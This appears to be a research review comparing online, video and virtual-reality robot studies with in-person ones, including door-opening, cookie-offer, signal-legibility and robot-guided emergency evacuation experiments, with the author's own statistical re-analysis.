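In the follow task, people who watched the real robot on video rated its competence higher (5.05) than people who walked behind it did (4.65). In the art task, the video viewers' average was lower than that of the people who met the robot. The second gap could be chance, so the reversal only suggests that the effect of video depends on what the robot is doing. Someone walking behind a robot may notice every hesitation, while someone who has to find the robot and work with it, as in the art task, may get more evidence that it is useful.

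In the art task, people who took part, in the laboratory or the simulation, rated the robot as more competent than people who watched (5.56 against 5.20). In the follow task, the significant difference was between the real and simulated environments (4.85 against 4.55). Tsoi and colleagues call both effects very small (d = 0.18 and 0.16), but those figures look too low. With 80 people in each group, the p-value of 0.04 for the follow task corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

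In both tasks, people rated the robot's ability to understand them about 0.3 points higher on a 5-point scale in the simulation than in reality. Tsoi and colleagues suggest this may be because the avatars behaved much more simply than real people, which would leave the robot with less to misunderstand. Discomfort did not differ significantly between groups, though in the art task people who met the robot reported slightly more than those who watched it on video (2.06 against 1.71 out of 7, p = 0.06).

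Participants found the simulated versions more tiring. They rated mental demand at 3.15 out of 7 in the simulated environment and 2.45 in the real one, and reported more frustration in the simulation. Effort was lowest for people who met the robot, even though they walked around a room while the others sat at a computer. This could affect feedback beyond ratings of the robot, since tired participants may give less careful answers.

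But Tsoi and colleagues used flyers and word of mouth to recruit the people who met the robot, and Prolific to recruit everyone else, so any comparison of meeting the robot with another format also compares local volunteers with crowdworkers. The volunteers may have rated the robot as less competent in the follow task because it was physically there, or because they were harsher judges.

Comparisons among the three Prolific groups avoid this problem, though none of those people met the robot. In the follow task, crowdworkers who watched the simulation rated the robot's social information processing 0.18 points higher than crowdworkers who watched the real laboratory. The gap between participants in the simulation and participants in the laboratory was 0.49 points. The extra 0.31 points could come from the robot's presence, the difference in recruits or chance. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge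 the problem and propose repeating the study with everyone in person.

Politeness could also affect such comparisons. Experiments have found that people give socially desirable answers to computers, so they might rate a robot more kindly when it is nearby than when they are at home. Tsoi and colleagues' results show little sign of this. The people who met the robot rated its competence on a phone, between stretches of following it, and gave it lower ratings than people who watched the same sessions from home. Politeness might still have raised the in-person ratings a little if local volunteers would otherwise have been much harsher than crowdworkers.

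### When the participants come from one pool

In *Investigating the Validity of Online Robot Evaluations*, Babel, Asenbauer and colleagues (2021) had the same 29 people evaluate three commercial service robots, first online and then in a laboratory, so the two sessions did not differ in who took part. The results were highly comparable for trust, fear, and how human or uncanny the robots seemed. The robots also differed from one another in the same way in both sessions, except on reliability and on whether people intended to use them.

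A company choosing between the three robots would probably care most about the exceptions, reliability and intention to use. An online session may give people little chance to see a robot fail or to imagine living with it.

The agreement between the sessions is less convincing because everyone did the online session first. In the laboratory, people could remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. They were also already familiar with the robots, which might have reduced any fear they would have felt on first meeting them. If half the participants had started in the laboratory, Babel and colleagues could have compared first impressions in the two settings.

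Mara and colleagues avoided the order problem by assigning each person to one format. Their 119 participants, many of them visitors to a technology museum in Austria, watched a four-and-a-half-minute conversation between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each person watched it live, through a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. A hidden technician controlled Roboy so that every performance followed the same script, and the cameras filmed from where the live audience sat. Everyone took part on site, so the comparison between live and screen comes close to isolating the effect of the robot's physical presence.

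People felt closer to the live robot and more involved in the scene. Average scores for this immediacy, on a 7-point scale, were 4.88 live, 4.48 in virtual reality, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 on the ordinary screen. But the format made no significant difference to how likeable or eerie people found Roboy or whether they would buy such a robot. People who saw it live rated it more human-like than those who saw it in virtual reality (3.53 against 2.91), but the differences between live and screen ratings were not significant.

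This is some of the best evidence that people can feel a robot's presence without changing their opinion of it. The setup also favoured video, because the audience only watched Roboy sit on a stool and talk about appointments and web searches. It never approached anyone or handed anything over. With about 30 people in each group, a comparison between the live robot and the ordinary screen had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Mara and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed smaller differences.

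In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) had 30 participants tour a small art gallery with Temi, a wheeled robot that talked about the paintings. They randomly assigned ten people to walk through a real gallery, ten to tour it in virtual reality, and ten to steer through a game-like version on a screen with a gamepad. At each painting, participants could ask for more information or move on.

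Average trust was 84 out of 100 with the physical robot, 79 in virtual reality and 82 on the screen. These differences weren't significant, and Plomin and colleagues conclude that both virtual formats are suitable for studying such robots. The sample is much too small to support that conclusion. With ten people per group, the difference between two formats would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Plomin and colleagues also note that the trust questionnaire had questionable reliability in this study.

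### Doing what the robot asks

Questionnaires can't show whether people would follow a robot's instructions. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on this question, which used Nico, a robot with a head, arms and torso. According to Liang and Nejat, 22 people had Nico in the room and 22 saw it on a screen. Nico asked them to move books around and, in one request, to throw some in a rubbish bin.

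People were more likely to comply with the physical robot than with the one on a screen, and they did so faster, especially when it asked them to throw the books away. They also found the interaction more natural. Both groups came from a university and had the same tasks, so the difference is hard to attribute to crowdworkers or question wording. Safety researchers who run remote studies could therefore underestimate how readily people follow a strange instruction from a machine in the same room.

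Other experiments in Liang and Nejat's review give a mixed picture of compliance:

| What the robot did | Participants | Result with the robot in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on answers to shape puzzles, after which people could change them | 60 students | More influence on people's decisions |
| Greeted shoppers, chatted and asked to take their photograph | 7,685 people in a shopping mall | More response and commitment, but no more compliance |
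| Gave ambiguous feedback during a search for targets in radar images | Adults | No significant difference in compliance or accuracy |

The puzzle experiment is the closest to a study of AI advice because it measured reliance directly. People relied more on the robot when it was in the room and rated it as more credible. Whether the extra reliance is good depends on how often the robot's advice was right. If the robot's presence makes people change correct answers as readily as wrong ones, it increases over-reliance.

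The results may be mixed because physical presence matters most when a request is odd enough for people to consider refusing. People can easily ignore a robot on video that tells them to throw away a book, whereas feedback on a radar image involves no unusual request. A few experiments with different robots cannot establish this, but researchers could test it by having one robot make ordinary and strange requests both on screen and in person.

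A robot's physical presence can also help people perform better. Liang and Nejat describe an experiment in which 100 students solved logic puzzles with advice from Keepon, a small chick-shaped robot. The students did better when it sat next to the laptop than when it appeared on the screen with the puzzle. They also found the on-screen robot more distracting, so its placement may explain some of the difference. Tsoi and colleagues cite a study in which people made fewer mistakes when exercising with a robot coach in the room than with one on live video.

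### How close people stand

Robotics researchers often treat how far people stand from a robot as a sign of how they feel about it, but they disagree about what the distance means. Bainbridge and colleagues found that people gave the physical robot more personal space than the one on the screen, which researchers have read as respect. Plomin and colleagues took standing closer as a sign of trust, so by their measure the extra space would indicate less trust.

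Plomin and colleagues also found a difference in the other direction. On the way to the first painting, people followed the physical robot at an average distance of 0.74 metres, the one in virtual reality at 0.98 metres and the one on the screen at 1.98 metres. The difference was large and significant, even with only ten people per group. If distance measured trust, people would have trusted the robot on the screen much less than the physical one, although they gave the two almost the same trust score.

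The participants themselves gave more practical explanations. Two who used the screen said they stayed back to see the robot and the painting at once. Another felt unsure how to use the gamepad, and the six people who had never used one kept a greater average distance than the four who had. The robot also couldn't bump into anyone in the virtual versions of the gallery, where it and the visitor could pass through each other.

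The gap shrank as the tour went on. At the first painting, people using the screen stood 0.87 metres further from the robot than people in the real gallery did, but by the fifth the difference was 0.12 metres. Plomin and colleagues think this could help explain why earlier comparisons of virtual reality and physical robots disagreed about distance, since researchers who measure it only once may do so while people are still learning to move around. They recommend longer practice sessions before such experiments, which would make the gamepad easier to use but would not widen the view on the screen.

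## Does an experimental effect survive when the study is repeated with a physical robot?

Only studies that make the same experimental change in both settings can show whether its effect survives, and many pairs of studies that seem comparable don't do this. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), people handled wires and checked a lamp while following spoken repair instructions, and the researchers compared their ratings with those from an earlier online version. Scores for trust and competence averaged 5.74 online and 4.87 in person, while ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. But the researchers compared only the two settings, so the result doesn't show whether a change that raises trust online would also raise it in person.

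At least five projects come closer to testing this. Their clearest effects were in the same direction with a physical robot, but most of the in-person samples were too small to show whether the size of the effects changed.

### Large effects and small samples

The door study by Hauser and colleagues tested two more versions online, one in which the robot only turned its head and one in which it only asked aloud for help. Each online participant saw all four versions in random order, while each person at the real door encountered just one of the two versions used there.

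| Robot's behaviour | Social intelligence, online (1–5) | "I would have done the same", online (1–5) | Social intelligence, in person (1–5) | Opened the door, in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 3.15 | 3.37 | 3.43 | 1 of 13 |
| Turned its head | 3.60 | 3.70 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Asked aloud | 3.61 | 4.28 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Turned its head and asked | 3.83 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 11 of 13 |

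Hauser and colleagues chose the two extremes for the real door because that comparison needed the fewest people. They calculated that detecting a difference in social intelligence scores between the spoken request and the head turn would have taken 6,902 participants. The in-person study therefore tested the contrast most likely to replicate, and it can't show whether the speech or the head turn causes the effect. Some people at the real door heard the request but never saw the head move, so the head turn may matter less there than on video.

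The in-person difference was 0.52 points on the questionnaire, or 0.79 standard deviations, and was just significant (p = 0.047). With 13 people per group, a true effect of that size would give a significant result about half the time. The standard error of the difference is √(1/13 + 1/13), or 0.39 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.9 times that, or 1.15 standard deviations (roughly 0.75 points).

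Hauser and colleagues had expected much better odds. They calculated that 22 people would give a 95% chance of detecting the effect, using an effect size from the online study (partial η² = 0.413, the share of variation that the robot's behaviour explained after removing differences between people). Online, each person rated every version, so differences between generous and harsh raters cancelled out. At the door, each person met the robot once, and those differences stayed in the data as noise. For two separate groups, a partial η² of 0.413 corresponds to a difference of

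d = 2√(0.413/0.587) = 1.68 standard deviations

but the online averages differ by only about 0.93 standard deviations. At that size, the study needed about 62 people. Hauser and colleagues treat the significant result as confirming their sample-size estimate, but it looks more like good luck.

The share of people who opened the door is better evidence. It rose from 8% to 85%, with a 95% interval for the increase of about 40 to 90 percentage points. A sample of 26 people is enough to establish an effect that large, although the effect may have arisen partly because people who met the silent robot didn't know what it wanted.

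Lebrun and colleagues had between 54 and 60 people in each in-person group of their cookie experiment. They added the two dollars because an offer that seems too generous can make people suspect a hidden catch, such as a poisoned cookie. For comparison, some participants got the offer from a man instead of the robot. Online participants, who saw only a photograph, said whether they would eat the cookie. In person, the man or the robot called out to people passing through university buildings in New Zealand and offered real cookies. After exclusions, 466 online participants and 224 in-person participants remained. The coefficients of the published model imply these acceptance rates:

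| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, online | 53% | 40% | 13 points |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% | 31 points |
| Human, online | 26% | 12% | 14 points |
| Human, in person | 65% | 24% | 41 points |

The money made people less willing to accept in all four comparisons. Online, the odds of accepting the robot's offer were 1.71 times as high without the money as with it. In person, they were 3.61 times as high. The published interaction between offer and setting is not significant (p = 0.14), but because of how Lebrun and colleagues coded the model, that test covers only the human's offers. For the robot, the odds ratio was 2.1 times as large in person as online (95% interval 0.8 to 5.3), and the coefficients imply that this difference is not significant either (p = 0.12).

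Each of those tests uses only about half of the participants. If the setting changes the effect by the same factor for both givers, combining the tests gives a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.4. The extra money therefore probably put people off more in person than online.

The cause could be the real cookie or the different participants. The money may also have looked different to them, because the photograph showed a two-dollar coin, which is ordinary change in New Zealand but is not used in the United States.

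Acceptance levels followed a different pattern from the effect of the money. People were much more likely to accept a cookie from the human in person than online, but the setting made no significant difference to how often they accepted the robot's offers. When explaining their decisions, 54% of the online participants who imagined an offer from a human said they didn't take food from strangers, compared with only 5% of those who met him. One possible explanation is that people state a rule online that they don't follow when a friendly student offers them a cookie.

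In an earlier project with human givers, which Lebrun and colleagues partly replicated, people accepted more often online than in person, the opposite of what Lebrun and colleagues found. Adding money reduced acceptance by about the same amount in both settings, from 55% to 35% online and from 39% to 21% in person. Using that project to adjust Lebrun and colleagues' online acceptance rates would have moved them in the wrong direction.

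In the in-person study, Lebrun and colleagues also counted 388 people who noticed the robot and kept walking, which the online version could not record. That is more than three times the 116 people whose responses to the robot they analysed. Only 17 people ignored the human. Those who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious or trusting. Browser studies that require an answer also miss people who give no feedback, which may be the most common response to a robot in a corridor.

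### When people misread the machine's signals

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct a machine. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Tim Schreiter and colleagues tested two ways for a wheeled robot to tell people what it was doing. It could flash lights on its base, or a small humanoid robot mounted on top could gesture and speak. To signal an error, the base pulsed red, while the humanoid shook its head, crossed its arms and said that something had gone wrong. The other messages were that the robot was idle, needed attention, was about to turn, or could not get past an obstacle.

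Online, 97 people watched replayable clips of 5 to 20 seconds and chose each message's meaning from six options. At a science museum in Munich, 139 visitors watched the messages live in groups of 5 to 30 and answered on their phones or on paper. The average share of correct answers fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum. Random guessing would give about 0.17 if each message had one correct answer.

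Across both settings, people correctly interpreted 55% of the gesture-and-speech messages and 42% of the light signals. They also found gesture and speech easier to understand. Schreiter and colleagues say that performance dropped more for the lights than for gesture and speech in the museum, but they report tests only of the overall effects of setting and signal, not of their interaction. If they are right, an online study would have identified the better type of signal but underestimated its advantage in the museum.

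The robot's physical presence probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Museum visitors saw the robot from different angles, with other people around them, and could not replay a message they had missed. Schreiter and colleagues had also filmed the videos in a controlled laboratory and recruited the online participants separately, through an industrial fair, public places and social media.

The best signal for a fault is less clear. With both settings combined, 91% of people recognised the error message from gesture and speech, and 77% recognised it from the red light. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that the two are equally effective for errors, although their test found a significant difference. But when an obstacle blocked the robot, the red light made more people think there was an error (77%) than gesture and speech (54%) or gestures alone (28%). Some people who saw only the gestures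 thought the robot wanted attention. That mistake may do little harm if they walk over and see the obstacle.

A developer with only the online results would expect people to understand the robot almost twice as often as the museum visitors did. How often people understand the robot matters as much as the ranking when they are responsible for correcting it, because a worker who misreads a fault signal may not correct the fault. Even the museum figure could be too high for a warehouse. The visitors had agreed to watch the robot, the researchers had screened off the area to reduce distractions, and a sound marked the beginning and end of every message. A worker stacking boxes with their back to the robot would have none of this help.

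### Smaller effects and partial replications

Researchers in Linz, Austria, varied how much information people received in a tutorial before working with a robot. According to CoBot Studio's *CoBotStudio Praxis Guidelines* (2023), it was unclear how detailed these tutorials should be or how much the detail affects people's attitudes. The researchers compared 61 people who worked with a physical robot, an arm on a wheeled base, with 39 who worked with its virtual twin. They kept the procedure, the tasks and the robot's behaviour the same. The tutorial's effects replicated only partly. Trust and the other self-reports did not differ significantly between the two groups, but tasks took longer with the physical robot.

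*Teaming with a Robot in Mixed Reality* (2024) appears to describe the physical half of this comparison, since the project and the sample size are the same. Participants stood in an underwater scene projected onto the wall and floor of a museum space and played three games with the robot, including one about sorting algae. Beforehand, 31 of them watched a 55-second tutorial about safety and technical details. The other 30 watched a three-and-a-half-minute version that also explained the robot's signals and the gestures for calling it over.

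Participants answered seven questions before the tutorial, straight after it and again after the games: two about trust, one about their willingness to work with the robot and four about their confidence in doing so. A computer timed each game. Trust rose after the tutorials, but the longer one had no detectable advantage in trust, willingness or speed. Participants did rate the longer tutorial itself much more highly, by 1.46 standard deviations.

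There is therefore little for the virtual version to confirm or contradict. With groups of 61 and 39 people, the Linz comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average ratings of about 0.6 standard deviations. If half of the virtual group saw each tutorial, the tutorial's effect would have had to differ between settings by almost 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. In samples of this size, chance would often produce a partial replication even if the true effects were identical.

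The longer task times are harder to dismiss, because they show a difference in behavior that the questionnaires didn't detect. In interviews about the physical robot, people said they stepped out of its way as it approached and repeated gestures because they couldn't tell whether it had detected them. Either would slow a game, though people might do the same with a virtual robot.

*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (Shippy, Zhang and Fitter, 2025) tested how a robot should react to its own mistakes. Two of its studies used videos, one with 76 students and the other with 98 adults from the general US population. The third used a physical robot with 52 people on a campus. In the students' videos, the robot bumped a table, knocked over a cup or dropped a pen, then said nothing, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore. In all three studies, speaking after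 the error generally improved people's impressions of the robot, and there were few significant differences between swearing and mild language.

The benefit of saying something appeared with students and other adults, on video and in person, but the comparison between swearing and mild language is much less certain. In the student study, swearing caused more discomfort than mild language or silence. When Shippy and colleagues removed the table scenario, which included a religious curse, they found no significant difference in discomfort between any two versions. Another team could repeat the study in person with different swear words and get a different result for reasons unrelated to the robot's presence. Only 52 people took part on campus, so the lack of a clear difference does not show that swearing is as acceptable as "Oops".

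### How common such pairs are

Researchers seldom run the same manipulation in both settings, and when they do, they often change the participants too. Hauser and colleagues compared American crowdworkers aged 19 to 75 with people aged 18 to 28 at a door. Lebrun and colleagues compared American crowdworkers with people at a New Zealand university, nearly all students. Experiments with robots that guide people out of buildings in emergencies have also used both settings, though they mainly concern trust after a mistake.

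*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) cites some experiments in which online and in-person effects differed only in size, and others in which people responded to the robot in different ways. It also identifies a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. On video, a robot can reach for a stapler by mistake and then fetch a water bottle. In person, a participant may stop the robot when it grabs the stapler, and so never see the recovery that the researcher planned to study.

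Strait, Canning and Scheutz (2014), in *Let me tell you!*, pointed out that recommendations about how robots should phrase advice were based entirely on the reactions of people who had watched a robot advise someone else. A tactful suggestion may seem kind to an observer but irritate the person receiving it.

Researchers also don't know how often an in-person result would survive a second in-person study. In *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Gunes, Broz and colleagues consider better reproducibility essential for the field to mature. One group of robotics researchers repeatedly failed to reproduce established findings on social facilitation, the effect of being watched on how well people perform. They concluded that their field had trusted results from psychology too readily. But a few known failures aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, and a 2024 workshop at the robotics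 conference IEEE RO-MAN, *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, described the size of the field's replicability problem as unknown.

Psychologists have tested whether their findings replicate by having many laboratories repeat the same experiments. IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposed a similar project called Many Robots, but its organisers were still looking for studies to repeat. They wanted to choose findings of theoretical or practical value, because critics had accused earlier projects of picking studies that were easy to run or likely to replicate. If several laboratories also ran an online version of each study, they could compare the difference between online and in-person results with the ordinary variation between laboratories.

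The table gives the number of people analysed in each setting, except that the museum figure is the number recruited.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Remote or virtual sample | In-person sample | Shift in level | What happened to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Robot waited, or turned its head and asked for help | 385 | 26 | Ratings 0.1 to 0.3 points higher in person | Same direction; large effect on opening the door, but uncertain size for ratings |
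| Schreiter and colleagues | Lights, or gesture and speech | 97 | 139 | Correct answers fell from 0.65 to 0.35 | Gesture and speech did better overall; no reported test of whether lights lost more |
| Linz comparison | Short or long tutorial | 39 | 61 | No significant difference in self-reports; slower tasks with the physical robot | Replicated only partly |
| Lebrun and colleagues | Cookie alone, or cookie and $2 | 466 | 224 | More acceptance of the human's offers in person; no significant shift for the robot's | Same direction, and probably stronger in person |
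| Shippy and colleagues | Silence, mild language or swearing after an error | 76 students and 98 other adults | 52 | Not compared here | Speaking generally helped in all three studies; swearing and mild language differed little |

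## Do people stop trusting a robot after it makes a mistake?

Most effects that researchers have retested with a physical robot at least stayed in the same direction. Research on robots that guide people out of burning buildings looks like an exception. In a browser simulation of a fire, only 24% of people followed a guide robot that had earlier taken them on a pointless detour. In a real building with artificial smoke, all 13 people who had been through a similar detour followed the robot. Largely the same researchers ran both experiments, but the experiments differed in much more than the setting.

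### A robot to choose in a browser maze

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had Mechanical Turk workers steer through two simulated mazes laid out like offices. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. Some got a robot that went straight to the exit within 30 seconds. Others got one that wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit, or one that led them to a corner and stopped. The robot behaved the same way in both mazes, but nobody told participants this.

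In the bonus version, which 106 people completed, participants could earn $1 by getting out within 30 seconds. The bonus then shrank to nothing by 90 seconds. In the emergency version, 129 other people read that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. They had 60 seconds, so anyone who stayed with a bad robot would die in the simulation.

The table gives second-maze results for the 90 people in each version who had chosen the robot the first time. The counts come from the published summary of their comments.

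| | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot before the first maze | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Chose it again after poor guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Said they trusted it, after good guidance | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Said they trusted it, after poor guidance | 24 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Correlation between trust and choice (φ) | 0.42 | 0.75 |

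Poor guidance cut self-reported trust by 53% in both the bonus and emergency versions, but it affected behaviour less in the bonus version. There, people were only 13 percentage points less likely to choose a bad robot again than a good one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.17). In the emergency version, the difference was about 45 points. Of the 67 people in the bonus version who used the robot again, 23 did not say they trusted it, and about half of those 23 used it just out of curiosity.

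The effect of poor guidance on people's choices was therefore about 32 points larger in the emergency version (95% interval roughly 9 to 54 points). Robinette and colleagues think the effect was smaller in the bonus version because the bonus put too little at risk. But they ran the two versions as separate experiments, and the emergency robot also had waving arms and emergency signs, so these differences may have contributed. The two studies got different results on whether people act on their distrust, even though both were online and used the same mazes and recruitment platform.

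In pilot tests of other failures, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Robinette and colleagues dropped that failure and several others because people took too long to recognise them.

### A virtual office and a real one

An earlier online experiment resembles the building study more closely. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a simulated robot led Mechanical Turk workers to a meeting room, either directly or after a detour to another room, which it circled. Participants said whether the robot had done a good job. They then read an on-screen message that there was a fire and that they should leave by any path they wished.

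Participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed the way to an unmarked exit, but a marked exit was about as close, and people could also go back to the main entrance. Of the 56 people whose robot had earlier gone straight to the meeting room, 71% followed it out, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had made a detour. The difference is 47 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 31 to 63.

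Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a similar sequence in a real building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. The volunteers, mostly college students, had not been told to expect an emergency. They followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, drove it into the wrong room and twice around in a circle on the way. In the conference room, with the door closed, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

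Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, with its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was in the other direction and had exit signs.

All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot. According to Wagner's slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 of them had seen it make a detour and 13 had not. If only 24% of people would follow a robot after a detour, as in the virtual office, the probability that all 13 would follow it would be about one in 100 million.

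The effect of the detour also differs between the studies. It was zero in the building, with an interval of about −23 to 23 points, which excludes the 47 points found online. However, everyone in the building followed the robot, whether or not it had made the detour. The detour may have lowered the volunteers' trust, but not enough to change what anyone did.

People in the building were also more likely to follow a robot that had made no mistake. All 13 volunteers did, compared with 71% of people online. Something about the building made people more willing to follow the robot regardless of its earlier performance, so forgiveness cannot be the whole explanation.

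The researchers also tested worse failures with small extra groups. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Some still followed its instructions in the emergency. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

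The robot directed only six people to the dark room, according to Wagner's slides, and most of them did not leave by the door they knew. If four of the six behaved this way, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 96%. They may also have stood and waited rather than following the robot's directions.

### What else differed

Robinette and colleagues point out that a staged emergency is hard to make realistic, whether in simulation or in person, so nobody knows which result is closer to what people would do in a real fire. Simulations might mislead because people at a keyboard feel no danger and can calmly remember a robot's mistakes, but the three experiments also differed in many other ways.

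| | Browser maze | Browser office | Real building |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people decided | Chose "robot" or "no robot" before moving | Robot in view, and text said any path was allowed | Robot in view outside the door |
| When the robot erred | In the previous timed maze | On the way to a meeting room | On the way to a conference room |
| Exits people knew about | None | The entrance, and a marked exit nearby | The marked doorway they had used |
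| Danger | A lost bonus, or dying on screen | Text and a countdown | Smoke and an alarm |
| Researchers | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | On site |
| Participants | Mechanical Turk workers | Mechanical Turk workers | Volunteers, mostly students |
| Used or followed the robot after poor guidance | 70% (bonus), 52% (emergency) | 24% | 100% |

The virtual office matched the building on the first three rows much better than the maze did. If those differences had caused the gap, the office results should have been closer to the building's than the maze results were, but they were further away. Part of the fall from 52% in the maze to 24% in the office may be because the maze figures leave out people who never wanted a robot. Still, the explicit choice, the timing of the error and people's knowledge of the exits are unlikely to explain why everyone in the building followed the robot.

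Higher stakes don't obviously explain it either. In the browser maze, people were less forgiving when their simulated survival was at risk than when they could lose a dollar. If that pattern held in a smoky corridor, we would expect fewer people to follow the robot. Real fear might have a different effect, because frightened people may follow the nearest guidance without thinking about its record. But according to Wagner's slides, volunteers gave the building emergency low scores for realism. If they didn't believe in the fire, they had little to lose by following the robot, and their situation was closer to the bonus version of the maze, where 70% of people kept using a bad robot.

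People in the building may have missed the other ways out. They focused on the robot, and few noticed the exit sign. But in the virtual office, 126 of the 149 people across all groups who did not follow the robot went to the marked exit nearby.

The volunteers may not have trusted the robot too much. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) defines overtrust as underestimating the harm that following a robot could cause, the chance that its recommendation is wrong, or both. The smoke was in the corridor the volunteers had entered through, so the back of the building may have looked safer. Following a robot away from smoke could be sensible even if it had got lost ten minutes earlier. Walking towards a dark, blocked room is much better evidence of overtrust, but only a handful of people had the chance to do it.

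The Georgia Tech Research Institute article suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Volunteers may also have deferred to the researchers who had asked them to follow it. Some evidence suggests that people comply with robots even when no experimenter has asked them to. Wagner's slides describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which students did not know they were in an experiment, and 80% of them opened a secure door for a robot with an excuse. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in. That robot had made no mistakes, but Robinette and colleagues cite another in-person experiment, by Salem and colleagues, in which people carried out a robot's odd requests despite its errors.

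These results don't separate the effect of being in the building from the effect of who took part. Mechanical Turk workers may judge a robot more harshly than students at a technical university do, or be more used to tasks designed to trick them. Researchers could easily have tested this by giving the browser version to volunteers from the same campus.

The effect of a mistake also varies widely among online studies. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a simulation that compared one robot leading people all the way out with several robots that each pointed them to the next. In some versions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction. The table shows the share of people who followed the robots' guidance.

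| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leads the way, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One robot leads the way, crowd runs the other way | 45% | Under 12% |
| Robots point the way in turn, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point the way in turn, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

When there was no crowd, following fell by 15 points after the leading robot made a mistake, about a third of the fall in the earlier virtual office. Designs that look similar can therefore produce very different effects, even among online studies. The volunteers in the building had no crowd to copy, and adding one might have made them less likely to follow the robot too.

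A different kind of finding from the same research programme did hold up in person. *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (2016) tested whether people understood a guide robot's directions when they saw a simulated robot, a video of a real one or the physical robot. Wagner reports little difference between the three formats, and a robot with two arms gave the clearest directions in all of them. So people online and in person probably understood the guide robot's signals equally well but differed in whether they acted on them. Overall, Wagner says the physical experiments meant to check the group's simulations had mixed results.

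### The virtual-reality replication

Wagner's group later compared a physical evacuation with a virtual one much more carefully. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a study whose plan the researchers registered before they collected the data. They built a virtual copy of the environment from an earlier physical experiment and repeated the procedure in it. Participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of nearer ones they knew.

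The results in virtual reality and in the real building matched closely on which exit people chose, how long they took to leave and how much they trusted the robot. The researchers also used the virtual-reality data to build a model of how people move, which predicted evacuees' paths in the real building with an average error of 0.42 centimetres.

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the physical half. An experimenter introduced each participant to a robot, which led them to a room with cubicles. Four minutes after the participant sat down to read, smoke alarms went off and the robot gestured towards the door. Of the 14 people in this condition, 12 followed it. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023) covers the wider project, which tested 112 people across several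 conditions. About 95% of them followed the robots' guidance.

In the replication, people in both settings had the same task, alarm and exits, and nobody chose a robot from a menu. With several of the earlier differences removed, replacing the real corridor and robot with virtual ones seems to have changed little. That counts against the idea that people ignore a robot's guidance merely because the danger is simulated.

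But the study doesn't stage a mistake. The robot leads people to the room, waits, and guides them out. The study therefore compares how much people follow and trust the robot after competent guidance. It can't show whether a detour would reduce following in virtual reality but not in the building, which is where the earlier studies disagree. It also doesn't show what happens when people take part at home through a browser.

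Agreement is also easier to find when nearly everyone does the same thing. If the comparison used the 14 people in the physical experiment, the true share of people who would follow the robot in person could be between about 60% and 96%. A virtual-reality result of either 70% or 90% would fit within that range.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario the group built in which the robot makes two obvious navigation errors during a tour of university buildings. A gunman or a fire then interrupts the tour, and the robot leads people away from marked exits. To stop participants from assuming that they must follow, the robot tells them beforehand that they can leave by any exit, and has them lead the way out of one building. The group also planned to run the study at two universities to see whether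 the results depended on campus.

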